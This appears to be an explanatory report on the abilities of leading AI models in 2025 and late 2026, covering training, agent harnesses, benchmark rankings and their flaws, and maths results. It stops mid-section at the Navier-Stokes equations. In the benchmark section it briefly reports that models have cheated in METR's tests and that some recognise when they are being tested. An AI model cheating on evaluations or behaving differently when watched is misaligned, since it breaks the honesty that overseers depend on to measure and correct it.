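# What the best large AI models can and cannot do: the state of the art in 2025 and a year later

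## What is a large AI model, and which were the best in 2025?

A large AI model is a computer program that produces text, code or other output using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer starts with random values and runs a training procedure that adjusts them using a very large body of data until the output becomes useful. The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Most of them now accept images as well as text. People in the field call the most capable general models at a given time "frontier models".

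In 2025, developers trained nearly all their leading models to work through a problem in writing before answering. They also connected the models to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that a model could carry out a job over many steps. Businesses want both abilities, but the same abilities worry researchers who fear a takeover, meaning AI systems gaining lasting control over decisions that humans can no longer reverse. Informed people disagree about how close a takeover is, and much of their disagreement is about what the models can do.

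### How developers make a model

The stages of training are easiest to see through one example. Suppose an online shop's checkout page charges the wrong total when a customer enters two discount codes, and a programmer asks a model to fix it. The programmer doesn't know yet that the software adds the two percentages together instead of applying one after the other. Discounts of 20% and 10% on a $100 order should leave $72, but the shop charges $70.

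In the first stage, pretraining, the developer gathers a huge collection of text and computer code, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns a great deal, because it is hard to predict the next line of a checkout program without some grasp of how checkout programs work. The result, called a base model, has most of the knowledge needed for the discount bug, but it makes a poor assistant. Given a bug report, it may well produce a second bug report, since one often follows another on the web.

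Post-training turns the base model into something that responds to requests. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on sample requests paired with good answers. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model tries tasks and the procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. A machine can score attempts at fixing bugs. The developer takes a program with a known fault and a set of tests that fail because of it, has the model produce, say, eight repairs, and runs the tests on each. If three repairs pass, the average score is 3/8, or 0.375. The procedure then makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and the steps in the failing attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.375. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a method of this type, which compares each attempt with others at the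 same task. A task that the model always or never solves therefore doesn't change the model, because every attempt's score equals the average.

This kind of training needs answers that a machine can check, and mathematics and programming provide many of them. By October 2025, every major general-purpose model went through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), an update on the international scientific report that Yoshua Bengio chairs. The update found the most striking gains where answers are easy to verify.

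### From a model to an agent

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, which is text for its own use. With the discount bug, the model might use the chain to work out what a $100 order should cost, compare that with what the code returns, find the line that adds the percentages, and check whether the order of the codes matters (it doesn't) before proposing a change. Writing helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer chain allows more computation on the problem, and later steps can use the intermediate results.

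Customers could therefore buy more computation at the time of answering, though the returns can diminish steeply. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles built to resist memorisation, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking solved 52.9% at $1.90 a task in December 2025, while GPT-5.2 Pro solved 54.2% at $15.72 a task, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. Pro cost about eight times as much for a gain of 1.3 percentage points. A year later, users could no longer turn reasoning off in the top models. Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers, and the lowest reasoning setting on GPT-6.2 Astra is "low", according to TecAdmin (2026), a technical site that compiles the vendors' own pages.

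None of this lets a model open the shop's files. A model outputs tokens and does nothing else. The rest is the work of the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a task. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook, define an agent of this kind as the language model plus its harness, running in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing. For the discount bug the loop might go like this:

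1. The harness puts together a prompt from its standing instructions, the programmer's request and a description of the available tools.
2. The model writes some reasoning and then, in a fixed format, a command to search the shop's code for the word "discount".
3. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text.
4. The model asks for the pricing file, produces a corrected line that multiplies instead of adding, and asks for a run of the shop's tests.
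5. One test fails, because the code that prints receipts has the same mistake. The harness adds the error message to the text, and the model's next output corrects that file too.
6. The tests pass. The model writes a summary with no further command in it, and the harness stops.

The model retains nothing between steps except what the harness feeds back in, so the amount of text it can take in at once limits the jobs it can do. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could handle about 33,000 tokens and GPT-5 about 400,000. The flagship models of November 2026 can handle about a million. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it.

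### The leading models of 2025 and late 2026

| Model | Developer | Released | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | open |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | closed |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | closed |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | closed |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | closed |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | closed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | closed |
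| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | closed |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | closed |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | closed |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 10 November 2026 | closed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | closed |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 18 November 2026 | closed |

No company held the lead for long in 2025. The software developer Simon Willison noted at the time that OpenAI had reportedly declared a "code red" on 1 December over competition from Gemini 3, and that it announced GPT-5.2 ten days later (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5.2*). According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, the new model matched Gemini 3 Pro on many benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models, and clearly beat it on others. Many of those scores were OpenAI's own. A few weeks later,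 Willison described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as an inflection point because, in his impression, they made many harder coding problems solvable (Willison, 2026).

The ranking was no more settled in November 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. Both models cost $8 per million tokens in and $40 per million out, so the saving would have to come from shorter output or from the test conditions. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news round-up, points out that OpenAI chose those conditions and left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had stood in for Fable. Anthropic itself reported that Fable scored 51.4% on AutomationBench, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9%. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he found Astra more intelligent but less useful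 in many ways, and that he still worked mostly with the older Claude Opus 5.5. He was still calling Astra the latest frontier model in early December. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the company's next class of models as still to come, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of two of its 2025 models, o3 and GPT-5, for 11 December 2026, sixteen months after GPT-5 appeared.

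R1 differs from the other models in the table because its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it and DeepSeek cannot withdraw it. At its release R1 was close behind the leaders. DeepSeek reported results on a par with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had first previewed four months earlier. The gap in late 2026 is harder to measure in months. Every flagship model of that November was closed. Qwen4-Max was closed too, although its developer, the Chinese company Alibaba, had released many earlier Qwen models with open weights. TecAdmin confirms that Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max. When a company doesn't release the weights of its best model, open models fall further behind, however good its research is. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz treats a large American lead in closed models as a fact but gives no figure, and R1's four months would be a poor estimate of its size.

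### Where the gains came from

For years outsiders could only guess how much of the progress came from better base models and how much from what developers did to them afterwards. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a pretraining score for 13 models, beginning with GPT-3.5 of 2022, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The score is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. For a text of *N* tokens it is

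$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5 after the first three words, that token adds 0.69 to the sum, and at 0.05 it adds 3.0. Lower is better. OpenAI measured the score on code from its own internal codebase that it had held out of training.

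GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. The differences compound with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the true text about three million times the probability that a model at 0.91 gives it.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the loss series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Most of the small early fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although almost three years separate them. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost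 entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

Other evidence fits that. Obsolete reports that GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 on a composite of leading benchmarks and GPT-5 scored 69, so ability rose steeply while the loss hardly moved. A year before the series came out, Bengio and colleagues had concluded that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs. Ability and loss could also diverge because of chain-of-thought reasoning, which OpenAI says drastically raises a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity.

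Still, the flat stretch may partly reflect a change in how OpenAI cuts text into tokens, made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The score is an average per token. If the old method cuts a passage into 250 tokens and the new one into 240, a model that predicts the passage exactly as well as before would go from 0.91 to about 0.95, because the same total is divided by fewer tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this, in which case the scores understate the improvement after GPT-4. He also reports a worry from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on AI scaling, that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but allows that it is possible, since OpenAI concedes that the held-out sample is small.

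Loss also depends on the test text. A developer that trains a model on more code will probably get a lower loss on code, whether or not the model improves at anything else, and Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one likely source of gains. Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Equal reductions in loss also do not represent equal gains in ability. Part of any text is unpredictable, which sets a floor on loss. Nobody knows where that floor is, but OpenAI expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models approach it.

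Raschka disputes that there was a plateau. He thinks pretraining kept improving and simply attracted less attention than reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 supports his view. OpenAI released this larger model in February 2025, and its loss was already similar to that of GPT-5.5 about a year later. OpenAI could therefore already build a better base model, but it was expensive, and the company built its main products on others. By Obsolete's figures, processing a million tokens cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5. Prices also reflect hardware and profit margins, but a drop that large suggests that OpenAI used much of its progress in pretraining to lower costs instead of loss. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which would do much to settle the question.

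Post-training and reasoning seem to account for most of the new ability that OpenAI's users saw between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This does not mean that pretraining had stalled in those years, and the series covers only one company. The only outside result on the same scale is from Microsoft, which scored its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission and the same method of splitting text into tokens. Mowshowitz reports that the result was 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

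Base models have been improving quickly again since early 2026, adding to the gains from the newer methods. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only to a smaller extent to help from its own AI systems. The last model in its series is an internal one with an even lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

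## How are the models ranked, and how far can the rankings be trusted?

Pretraining loss is a poor predictor of which finished model will do a job best, so developers and outside testers rank models by giving them tasks and scoring the results. Much of the argument over how close AI is to dangerous abilities depends on these scores, but two careful rankings from the same autumn can order the same models differently.

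### How testers score an answer

The nine tests in the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently of their developers, use most of the common scoring methods. The simplest is to compare answers with a key. For multiple-choice questions, a short program finds the letter the model chose and checks it against the key. Open questions are harder to score because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as "one half" and "0.5". For the 1,000 open questions of HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the older test Humanity's Last Exam, a second model decides whether the answer matches the key.

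Testers check programming tasks with unit tests, small programs that check whether the code does what it should. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, a model completes a task only if the test suite passes. AutomationBench-AA tests office work in simulated versions of products such as Gmail and Salesforce, and a program then checks the state the model left them in. The model earns credit for each objective it met, but gets zero if it broke something it should have left alone.

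No program can check a written analysis this way, so testers write a rubric, a list of things that a good answer must contain, and usually have another model grade the answers against it. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks on long professional documents and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task, and an answer counts only if it meets every criterion for its task. The best score in October 2026 was 33%. Under this rule, a model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would still score only about 34% (0.92 to the power of 13).

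A model used as a grader may also favour answers from models in its own family. Artificial Analysis tries to reduce this bias in AA-Briefcase, its test of multi-week office projects, by splitting the grading among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of these graders compare two submissions and pick the better one.

### Votes and Elo ratings

Arena, a website formerly called LMArena, leaves the comparison to its visitors. A visitor sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If model A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and model B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, the expected share of votes for A is

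$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

In June 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the list with 1470 points (Buntz, 2025, *New Gemini 2.5 Pro model achieves top-tier science and coding performance*). In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the list by the Chinese news site IT之家. With a gap of 24 points, the leader's expected share is 1/(1 + 10^(−24/400)) ≈ 0.53, so about 53 out of 100 visitors who compared the two models would prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

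Even that small lead is uncertain. Arena's margin of error is 10 points either way for the first-ranked model and 9 for the seventh. If the two errors are independent, the true difference is probably between about 10 and 38 points, which gives an expected share of 51% to 55%. The models ranked seventh to tenth were within two points of each other.

Votes also measure what visitors like, which is only part of ability. On the general list, Fable 5.2 had the same rating as Claude Opus 4.6, which is several versions older, and no OpenAI model was in the top ten. On Arena's separate list for building web pages, Fable 5.2 led Gemini 4 Carbon by 1824 to 1769, so it would be expected to win 58% of votes between the two. It also had a clear lead on the list for agents. A likely explanation is that most leading models now answer everyday questions well, so voters choose by taste, while harder jobs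 leave more room for one answer to be plainly better.

### Composite scores

No single test covers everything, so several organisations combine many of them. The research group Epoch AI puts models and benchmarks on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index fits a logistic curve to the scores on each benchmark. In its basic form, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

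$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability, *D*<sub>b</sub> the benchmark's difficulty, and *a*<sub>b</sub> the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch fits all these numbers together, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests.

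The formula also explains saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 130 scores 50% and one with a capability of 140 scores 88%. Between 150 and 160, the score rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%, although capability has grown by the same ten points. Someone who followed only this benchmark in the news would conclude that progress had stopped.

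Epoch AI set the scale so that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that November, according to the data published with Epoch AI's analysis of the acceleration, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161 in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's table of models. The top score therefore rose about 11 points in the eight and a half months after GPT-5. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

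The trend is more certain than any one model's score. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 158.4 to 170.3, a width equal to most of a year's progress at that rate. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, probably because any highly capable model could get a near-perfect score on an easy test. Only hard tests can narrow the range, and there are fewer of them.

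Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index more simply, as a weighted average, and changes the tests as models improve. At the start of 2026, GPT-5.2 ranked first on version 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro close behind. The top score was 50, down from 73 on the previous version, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Scores fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced three older tests with harder ones.

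Version 5, of 27 October 2026, gives knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each. It added FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept the model's change, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of command-line research tasks. The two new tests each count for 15% of the total. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55.

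The new version changed the standing of open-weight models the most. The best of them was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. The 12-point gap understates how far behind they were, because it is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released. Models that people could download scored at most 32, which is 26 points behind the leader. The choice of tests accounts for much of the change. Kimi scored 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Opus 5.5 scored 59%, and 37% on HLE-Diamond, where Opus scored 68%. Given how much each test counts toward the overall score, these two account for nearly 7 of the 12 points.

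The lead changed quickly after that. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported Gemini 4 Carbon in first place with 59, and PYMNTS then reported Claude Fable 5.2 in front with 65. A one-point gap means little, but six points is a more convincing lead, at least on this mixture of tests.

The ranking changes with the mix of tests. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* reports an index that gives more weight to areas such as finance. Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on that index in early October 2026, but it was eight points behind Opus 5.5 in Artificial Analysis's ranking later that month.

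| Model | Artificial Analysis, version 5 | Vals Index | Arena, general list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 67.0 | 1506 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 63.1 | not in the top ten |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 68.9 | 1520 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49 | 65.8 | 1503 |

Part of the disagreement may come from the testers running some of these models at different reasoning settings. Still, which model is best depends on the task.

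### The life of SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the best-known test of whether models can do a programmer's job. Its history shows how a carefully made benchmark gradually stops being useful.

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem consists of an issue (a reported bug or requested feature) and the change human programmers made to resolve it. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change without seeing the tests used to check it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others already pass and must still pass afterward. For the shop's checkout bug, one test would check that the $100 order now costs $72, and another that an order with a single discount code still has the right total.

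Some of these tests rejected correct solutions, and some issues were too vague to solve. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted their models' scores on it in nearly every major release. The best score rose quickly at first and then more slowly, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

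A slowdown like that could mean that the models had reached their limit or that the remaining problems were faulty. To find out, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults.

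The most common fault was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In a problem from the Pylint project, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for things the problem description didn't mention. One problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, comes from a change that fixed three separate issues. The model is shown only one of them, but the tests check all three.

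Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the set, so a model that solved all the others but none of these would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably, so the highest score a model could legitimately reach may have been lower still.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, involving the Django software, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not clearly specify. The model's chain of thought mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, which the model had apparently learned from the release notes. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the set, slightly more than the entire rise in scores over the previous six months.

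This is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI looked for more of it by having GPT-5 question three other models about every problem for up to 15 turns, while further models judged how much those three could recall. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a Django problem's ID, reproduced details of the task and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions during these conversations and might have revealed parts of them, OpenAI had a second judge check for leaks and reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

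On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to stop too. The evidence against the benchmark is good, because OpenAI had helped to build it, OpenAI's own models were among the contaminated ones, and anyone can check the faulty tests in public code. Epoch AI also rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Nobody has established how many points the contamination added to scores. Reciting a fix proves that a model saw it in training, but the model might have solved the problem anyway.

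OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a temporary replacement. The same questioning also found contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but less often, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

### Other reasons for doubt

Many testers now keep their questions secret. Artificial Analysis bases 60% of version 5 on tests with private questions or answers, a majority for the first time. Secrecy makes contamination less likely, but it also makes faults harder to find. Outsiders can see what is wrong with the Pylint problem because they can read it.

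Wrong answer keys are common enough to matter. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, cites a review of widely used tests in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. A model can get full marks on a test with a wrong key only by giving the same wrong answers. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab look for bad questions by comparing the answers of many models. For example, a question that weak models get right and strong models get wrong may be flawed. When experts checked the questions this method flagged, they found that up to 84% were flawed.

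Even a benchmark with sound questions stops being useful for ranking the best models once they can answer most of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.4% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, in June 2025, and Artificial Analysis dropped the test as saturated in September 2026. Another remedy is to remove only the questions that models can already answer. CritPt had 70 research-level physics questions, but its makers removed the 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt, and version 5 counts only the remaining 40. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on these. A model with that score that also solved all 30 removed questions would score 84% on the full set, so removing them can lower a strong model's score by 12 points.

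Rankings on small tests depend partly on luck. Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode 2.0 with 46%, and three models followed at 42%. The test has only 132 tasks, so a score of 46% has a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way. The comparison between the four models is somewhat more precise than that because they all did the same tasks, but a four-point lead is still small. *Measuring what matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that many announced wins were not tested statistically and could be due to chance. It also found that about half of the benchmarks claim to measure something abstract, such as "reasoning", without clearly defining it.

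The conditions of a test can matter as much as the model. In an Epoch AI study described by The Decoder, one model's results ranged from 74% to 80% depending on how the testers configured the test. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness could shift the score by up to 11%, The Decoder reports, which is more than the best score rose in the six months before OpenAI's audit. GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores from the same day, obtained with different harnesses, on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar games.

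A developer that reports its own scores decides which tests to publish, which harness to use and how long the model may reason. When OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, for example, it left out nine tasks. Such choices will tend to favour the developer's own product, even if the developer is honest. Outside testing removes that problem, but models have cheated in METR's tests, and some recognise that they are being tested.

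Companies can also influence a ranking that somebody else runs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Arena, objected that some companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best result. Because chance affects each rating, this raises the published one even if all the versions are equally good. If a company enters ten identical versions and each rating has a margin of error of 10 points, as Gemini 4 Carbon's had, the highest-rated version will on average be rated about 8 points too high. In the November 2026 list, that would have brought the model in seventh place level with the one in fourth. If the versions differ, the company can also pick the one that best suits Arena's voters. Stanford HAI notes research suggesting that a model's standing on Arena may partly reflect such adaptation.

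Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *The Capability Frontier*, which estimates how accurate the answers would be if someone always chose the best of 21 models for each question. Taking the model with the best results in a handful of trial runs overstated this accuracy by up to 8.7%, because some models had done best by luck.

### When scores are too low

After correcting for that bias, Fowler and colleagues still found that ordinary benchmark scores understate what existing models can do. They ran the 21 models, most from 2025, ten times each on 16 benchmarks. The best single model for each benchmark scored 82.4% on average. Choosing the best model for each question raised the average to 88.8%, because models fail on different questions.

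The authors describe this as a 54% reduction in errors. They averaged the reductions on the separate benchmarks, and the nearly saturated benchmarks raise that average. On GPQA Diamond, a rise from 94% to 99% counts as an 83% reduction, while on Terminal-Bench 2.0 a rise from 40.8% to 49.0% counts as only 14%. The reduction is about 36% when calculated from the two overall average scores. When the authors also choose the best of several attempts, their figure rises to 82%.

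These results are an upper limit, because they assume a judge that always recognises the right answer and costs nothing. How close anyone can get to that limit depends on the task. A programmer with a good set of tests can ask for ten solutions and keep one that passes, but someone who wants legal advice has no such test and would need to know the law already to choose between ten opinions. The study does not show that a real system can choose well, and most of its authors work at the AI company Martian.

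A single published score may also not show how much a model improves with more reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between the leader and the best downloadable models. A tester who uses a low setting may therefore report that a model can't do a task that it does quite well at a higher one.

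Which success rate to use depends on the consequences of a failure. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 80% of the time and its attempts are independent. In five attempts, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. An employer who wants to hand over a routine job should use the 33%, because the model has to get the job right each time. The 99.97% is more relevant to a security team worried about an attacker who has unlimited tries and needs to break in only once.

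## How good are they at mathematics and science?

Between early 2025 and late 2026, the best models went from failing most of the hardest exam questions to proving famous unsolved problems. A mathematician looking for a proof needs only one correct attempt, as long as someone can recognise it among the failures. The models have had much less success in laboratory science.

### Exam questions

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who held PhDs or were working towards them. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The set includes only questions that other experts in the field answered correctly and that most skilled people from other fields got wrong, even with web access. The best models answered about 75% correctly in December 2024 and 85% by October 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Google reported 93.8% for its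 Gemini 3 Deep Think before the end of 2025. Artificial Analysis later dropped the test, probably because that score leaves only about 12 wrong answers, some of which may be due to flawed questions.

Humanity's Last Exam was designed to remain difficult as models improved. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Most questions have a short answer, which another model grades. The best models scored about 5% at the start of 2025 and 25% in October. By the end of the year, Google reported 41% for Deep Think without tools.

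Some of the exam's official answers were wrong. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for biology, estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the answers to the chemistry and biology questions. The organisers' review of those subjects put the share at around 18%. The selection process probably contributed, because it accepted only questions that leading models failed. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong official answers, and the models can answer 90% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 97 of the 970 sound questions. It also keeps nearly all of the 30 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Faulty questions then make up 24% of the exam instead of 3%, unless human reviewers catch them. Claude Opus 5.5's 68% in October 2026 was on the refined HLE-Diamond, so it is not strictly comparable with the older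 scores.

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems in FrontierMath, a test from Epoch AI. The problems take specialists hours or days. Each has a definite answer, often a very large number, that a short program can check, so the test uses neither multiple choice nor grading models. Guessing almost never works, but a model can still reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, because only the answer is checked. Bengio and colleagues put the best score at about 10% at the start of 2025 and 25% in October. In December OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on the first three of the test's four tiers.

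FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, had 50 problems when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank to 43. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it that September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The corrections can explain only part of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answers, a perfect model would have scored 58%. OpenAI commissioned the original FrontierMath problems and has access to most of them, which is a reason for some caution about its models' scores.

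Progress in physics was similar. When physicists released the CritPt benchmark in the autumn of 2025, GPT-5 solved about 5% of its problems without tools. A year later, GPT-6 Astra solved 72% of the harder problems that remain.

### The 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, requires complete written proofs for six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for a gold medal. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit of two sessions of four and a half hours.

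The contest's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs independently and counted a score only when all three agreed. OpenAI's result therefore depends on graders it chose, although it published the proofs.

Both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in every row and every column stays bare. The minimum is 2,112, compared with 4,048 for the obvious plan of leaving the diagonal bare. On a 4 × 4 grid, the diagonal plan takes six tiles, while a 2 × 2 tile in the middle with four dominoes around it, like a pinwheel, takes five. A solver has to find the better pattern and then prove that no pattern uses fewer tiles. Most of the students scored zero on this problem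 too.

### From old solutions to new ones

Olympiad problems have known solutions, but when a model answers a problem believed to be open, it is easy to mistake a published solution it found for a new one. OpenAI made this mistake in October 2025, when its executives claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that were already published, as Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* (2026) recounts. The mathematician Thomas Bloom called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation".

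Seven months later Bloom verified a new result. Erdős had conjectured that if *n* dots are placed on a sheet of paper, the number of pairs exactly one centimetre apart can grow only very slightly faster than *n*. An OpenAI model found arrangements that exceed this limit. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist, observed that the model used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he thought no human should get credit for the solution itself.

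### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity *u* and the pressure *p* of a fluid change over time:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

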